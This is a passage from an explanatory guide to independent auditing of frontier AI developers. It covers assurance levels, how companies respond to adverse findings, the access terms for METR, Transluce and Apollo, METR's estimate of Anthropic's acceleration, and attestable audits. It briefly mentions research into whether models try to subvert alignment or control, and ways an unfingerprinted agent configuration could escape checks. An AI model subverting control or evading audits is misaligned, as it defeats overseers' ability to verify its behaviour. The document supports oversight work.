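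Tests can also become less useful as models improve. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* noted that the company's best task-based tests of automated research had saturated, which means models scored so high that the tests could no longer tell them apart. A company then has to find other evidence, which may be worse. Anthropic's February report had drawn on a survey about how people used its model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size and the framing and coarseness of its questions. METR's own research had also found that people answer such surveys unreliably.

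### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose frontier AI audits that would combine all this work. Auditors would run their own tests, repeat some of the company's, read internal records and interview staff. Audits vary widely in depth, so the proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels. The level describes how confident an auditor can be, not how safe the company is, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are terrible.

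| Level | Time | Main access | What a reader may conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, with filters on or off; a few internal documents; the company's written statements | The system behaved as reported in the auditor's tests, if the company's statements are true |
| 2, moderate | At least several months | Some of the model's internals; samples of training and test logs; records of decisions and incidents; interviews across departments | The auditor would probably have caught some honest mistakes, and practice roughly matches policy |
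| 3, high | Several years | Full access to all models; detailed logs; authority to look into any concern | The auditor would probably have found subtle errors, and looked seriously for deception |
| 4, very high | Continuous | A full understanding of systems, computing hardware and governance | The company isn't deceiving the auditor about anything important |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought level 1 was achievable immediately and level 2 could be ready by mid-2026, given enough investment. They recommended level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Nobody yet knew how to carry out the top two levels.

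Any audit a practitioner reads today is therefore likely to be at one of the two lower levels, where auditors may find mistakes but probably not fraud. Such an audit is still useful if she already has reason to think the company is honest and mainly worries that it has overlooked something. If she suspects the company of lying, a favourable level 1 audit should change her mind very little, because the auditor accepted much of what the company said.

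She should also look for an expiry condition. Brundage and colleagues want every conclusion to come with its assumptions and to lapse automatically when one of those assumptions stops being true. An audit of the coding agent might hold only until the maker changes the model or gives the agent a new tool.

Audits would benefit some of the people who proposed them, since the paper's contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, all of which examine AI companies. Their experience is a good reason to believe their account of what an auditor needs to see, but less of a reason to believe the paper's prediction that companies which pass audits will gain a competitive advantage. The long list of contributors is also limited evidence for the paper's claims, because the paper states that contributors don't necessarily endorse everything in it.

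### What companies do with the findings

An audit or test can find a problem without anybody fixing it. In November 2026, the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* examined whether AI companies publicly respond when outsiders find problems. Stephen Casper and three co-authors extracted 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models from 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026.

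The researchers then counted a finding as adverse if it was empirical, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and might be a credible hazard by the standards of the developers' own safety frameworks. Of the 211 adverse findings, 179 also met criteria for significant risk set in advance. For each of the 179, the researchers looked for a specific and proportionate response, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company had to have documented the response publicly and explicitly connected it to the finding. The researchers found no such response for 154 of the 179 findings (86%).

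Most of the 1,120 findings weren't adverse and needed no fix, so the result doesn't mean companies ignored 86% of what evaluators told them. A company would also count as not responding if it repaired a fault quietly or announced the repair without mentioning who had found the problem. Companies sometimes have good reasons for keeping quiet, since describing a fix can help attackers find the faults that remain. Deciding whether a response is proportionate takes judgment, and another team might have decided some cases differently.

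Some arithmetic shows how little the figure can settle. Let R be the share of findings that a company acts on, and d the share of those actions that it documents with credit to the evaluator. The study measured the product:

R × d = 0.14.

The data are consistent with companies acting on only 14% of findings and documenting every action, or acting on 70% and documenting one action in five. Brundage and colleagues provide some direct evidence of unpublicised action. They report that British and American government testers have found problems that developers fixed before release.

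The study shows that for most of these findings, an outsider can't tell from the public record whether the company did anything. A buyer who sees "independently tested" in a brochure may assume that the company fixed whatever the testers found. She should ask for the list of findings and what happened to each, and if the attack is public, she can rerun it on the current version.

Governments did little to force a response. The researchers found documented policy uptake for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action. They compared evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and concluded that AI needs similar formal procedures for responding to findings, fixing problems and checking the fixes.

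### Who pays, who grants access and what readers see

Practitioners turn to evaluators to avoid relying on a company's word, but most then have to rely on the evaluator's word because they can't repeat a private test or read a confidential log. The five things Goldman suggested a novice look at (arguments, agreement, credentials, interests and track record) therefore apply to the evaluator as much as to the company. The terms on which an evaluator works are usually easier to check and more relevant than its opinions, for which political critics have attacked some evaluators.

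Two recent arrangements illustrate those terms. METR assessed how fast Anthropic was improving its models and reported the results in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, set out the conditions of a planned review of OpenAI's alignment tests in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
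|---|---|---|
| Length | Eleven weeks, ending in October 2026 | Six weeks, starting in December 2026 |
| Payment | None, but free use of Anthropic's models | None, but OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |
| Control of access | Anthropic could decline requests | OpenAI decides on requests and approves Transluce's staff |
| What the company can remove | Any non-public information | Intellectual property and other non-public information, and all results on models used only internally |
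| What the evaluator can say about removals | Whether there were any, and whether its findings depended on them | Whether the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions |

Neither evaluator took a fee, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest. If a company pays its auditor and can choose another one next year, the auditor has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues want evaluators to disclose their financial relationships and wait before moving to or from a company they examine. They also want standard contracts, so companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor. Finally, they want a body to oversee the auditors, like the one that oversees the accountants of American public companies.

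Donations have drawbacks too, because an evaluator that relies on them can't easily grow to match the companies it examines and may worry about donors' opinions. According to METR, its supporters include foundations, individuals and Britain's AI Security Institute, and it earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. A wide range of donors makes it less likely that any one of them can influence a report.

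Evaluators can avoid taking a company's money more easily than they can avoid its control over access, because only the company can let them in. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold shares in a company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. But any evaluator that works inside a company depends on it to some extent, both for computers and for being invited back.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced four assessors together, but they are doing quite different jobs. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether OpenAI's models try to subvert attempts to align or control them. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also relays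 a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's work could well make OpenAI's models safer, but a practitioner who reads that OpenAI has four embedded assessors shouldn't count Goodfire as a fourth independent opinion.

In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics said the assessors would see too little. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She thinks talking to staff matters because they can point out what evaluators have missed. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation, which might well deter employees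 with serious complaints.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen these relationships and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Transluce itself says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Transluce has promised to publish which requests OpenAI declines, so readers will at least see what it couldn't examine.

Apollo has negotiated similar rights. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but can't ask it to remove a finding just because the finding is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Apollo calls these "meta-transparency" rights. Readers still don't see the missing evidence, but they can tell when to be less confident.

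### METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic is improving

METR's assessment of Anthropic is the clearest example so far of what deep access adds and what readers still have to take on trust. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR put in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR held around 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. It didn't try out the unreleased models and hadn't asked to.

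METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. Part of the evidence was an index of scores from many benchmarks, which had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

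Other people leave out much of this uncertainty when they report the result. AP (2026) summarised it as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. That is a fair summary for a general reader, but it omits the range and the restriction to well-specified tasks. Someone who read only this summary might expect Anthropic's models to be improving just as fast at open-ended work, which METR's benchmarks can't show.

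METR's access also exposed a difference between what Anthropic had told the public and what it believed. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the same report, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall speedup might plausibly have passed two. METR calculated from the private report's figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

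Anthropic's public statement was consistent with its central estimate, but a reader could have taken "not yet by a factor of 2" to mean a factor of 1.2. The difference mattered because the company's threshold was a doubling. No test of a released model could have revealed this. It took someone with access to both versions to compare them, as METR did before judging that Anthropic might already have crossed its early warning threshold.

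Readers can't check most of METR's reasoning, however. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers", a reason METR reported without endorsing. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check. METR said that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

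Redactions on this scale are avoidable. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions beyond what it pointed out. Because METR can make such statements, readers know to trust the earlier report's published evidence more than the November assessment's. If evaluators weren't allowed to mention redactions, the two would look equally complete.

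That leaves METR's reputation, which can be judged on some evidence. METR has told Anthropic that one risk report didn't support its own conclusion, and later that another had probably understated how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating. These criticisms are a reason to trust METR much more than an evaluator that always approved. The November assessment also disclosed that the team wasn't unanimous. The social ties and dependence on access that Gyges described are reasons to trust METR less. The evidence seems good enough to believe METR's account of what it saw, but hardly enough to treat the factor of two as settled, since METR itself doesn't.

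### The case for publishing the evidence

Cotra argues that outside investigators should publish as much as possible of the evidence behind their conclusions, a practice she calls evidence transparency. Readers would still have to trust an evaluator not to lie about what it saw, but they could judge for themselves what the evidence means. This asks much less of readers, who can often tell whether an evaluator is honest long before they can tell whether its scientific judgment is good.

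Cotra expects three benefits from publication. Companies would learn how their competitors handle safety problems in enough detail to try the same methods, which is hard now because sharing secrets with a rival is legally and socially awkward. Scientists outside the industry, who have more to lose from a catastrophe than to gain from faster progress, could help set standards. People could also judge the evaluators, so it would be harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one.

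Cotra cites METR's own investigation of the incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face as an example that went fairly well. The team published a description of its methods but not its prompts or code. She thinks anyone who reads the report carefully can interpret the events about as well as she can.

Brookings's distinction between access and evidence supports her case. METR's access at Anthropic produced some informative data, but also informal Slack polls in which employees said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. If it had reported only that it spent eleven weeks inside the company and found a large acceleration, readers couldn't have known whether the conclusion depended on benchmark scores or on emoji reactions to a Slack message.

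Anthropic's worries about misuse and trade secrets are reasonable, and a company that expects evaluators to publish its secrets will show them less. Working attacks should usually stay private at least until the company has fixed the flaw. But failure rates, the number of attempts and the date when employees began using a model reveal much less, and outsiders often need this information most.

Anthropic's redactions are a harder case, because the question was how quickly the company was improving its models, and the best evidence was about its methods for improving them. Someone who fears a race to build dangerous AI might agree that rivals shouldn't get that evidence. But Anthropic would also want to hide it for purely commercial reasons, so readers can't tell from its explanation which motive was stronger. This kind of secrecy would reduce Cotra's first benefit less than it seems, since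 companies could share how they monitor their models without sharing how they train them faster.

More than one outsider can examine evidence that has to stay secret. Transluce will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This is better than giving them only to managers, though the committee is part of OpenAI's governance. A regulator or a second evaluator would be a stronger check, especially if it saw the evidence before learning the first evaluator's conclusions.

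### Checking a result without seeing the model

Attestable audits reduce the need for trust by using processors that can seal off part of a computer, so that even the machine's owner can't read or change what happens inside. The developer loads its encrypted model into the sealed area and the evaluator loads a private test. The processor runs the test and produces a signed record of the score, along with digital fingerprints of the model, the test and the scoring program. Changing even one number in the model changes its fingerprint. Readers can check the signature without seeing the model or the test.

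Under this arrangement, the developer never sees the questions, so it can't train its model on them, and the evaluator never gets a copy of the model that it could leak. The developer also can't have one model tested and quietly attribute the score to another.

A signed record can't show that the test was any good, or that the threat model behind it covered the right attackers. The fingerprint also has to cover the coding agent's filters, its tools and its rule for switching models, as well as the model itself, because the agent's behaviour depends on them all. If the record leaves any of these out, the maker can change them without anyone noticing. Customers would then need proof that the service they are using matches the fingerprint, so the maker would have to run it on sealed hardware as well. Readers still have to trust the company that made the processor, and researchers have repeatedly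 found ways to break this kind of protection.

Brundage and colleagues propose related tools. At level 2, auditors would use statistical signatures to check that the model they examined is the one customers get. At level 3, they would also have tamper-evident records of how a company used its computing power. Much of this still needs research before auditors could use it on a whole company.

Such tools could have helped with part of METR's assessment. Anthropic could have kept its test scores secret while a sealed program calculated the trend and signed the result, and readers would then have known that 1.9 came from those scores. They would still have had to take METR's word for the 80% it attributed to AI, because METR reached that figure by weighing interviews and records, not by running a program.
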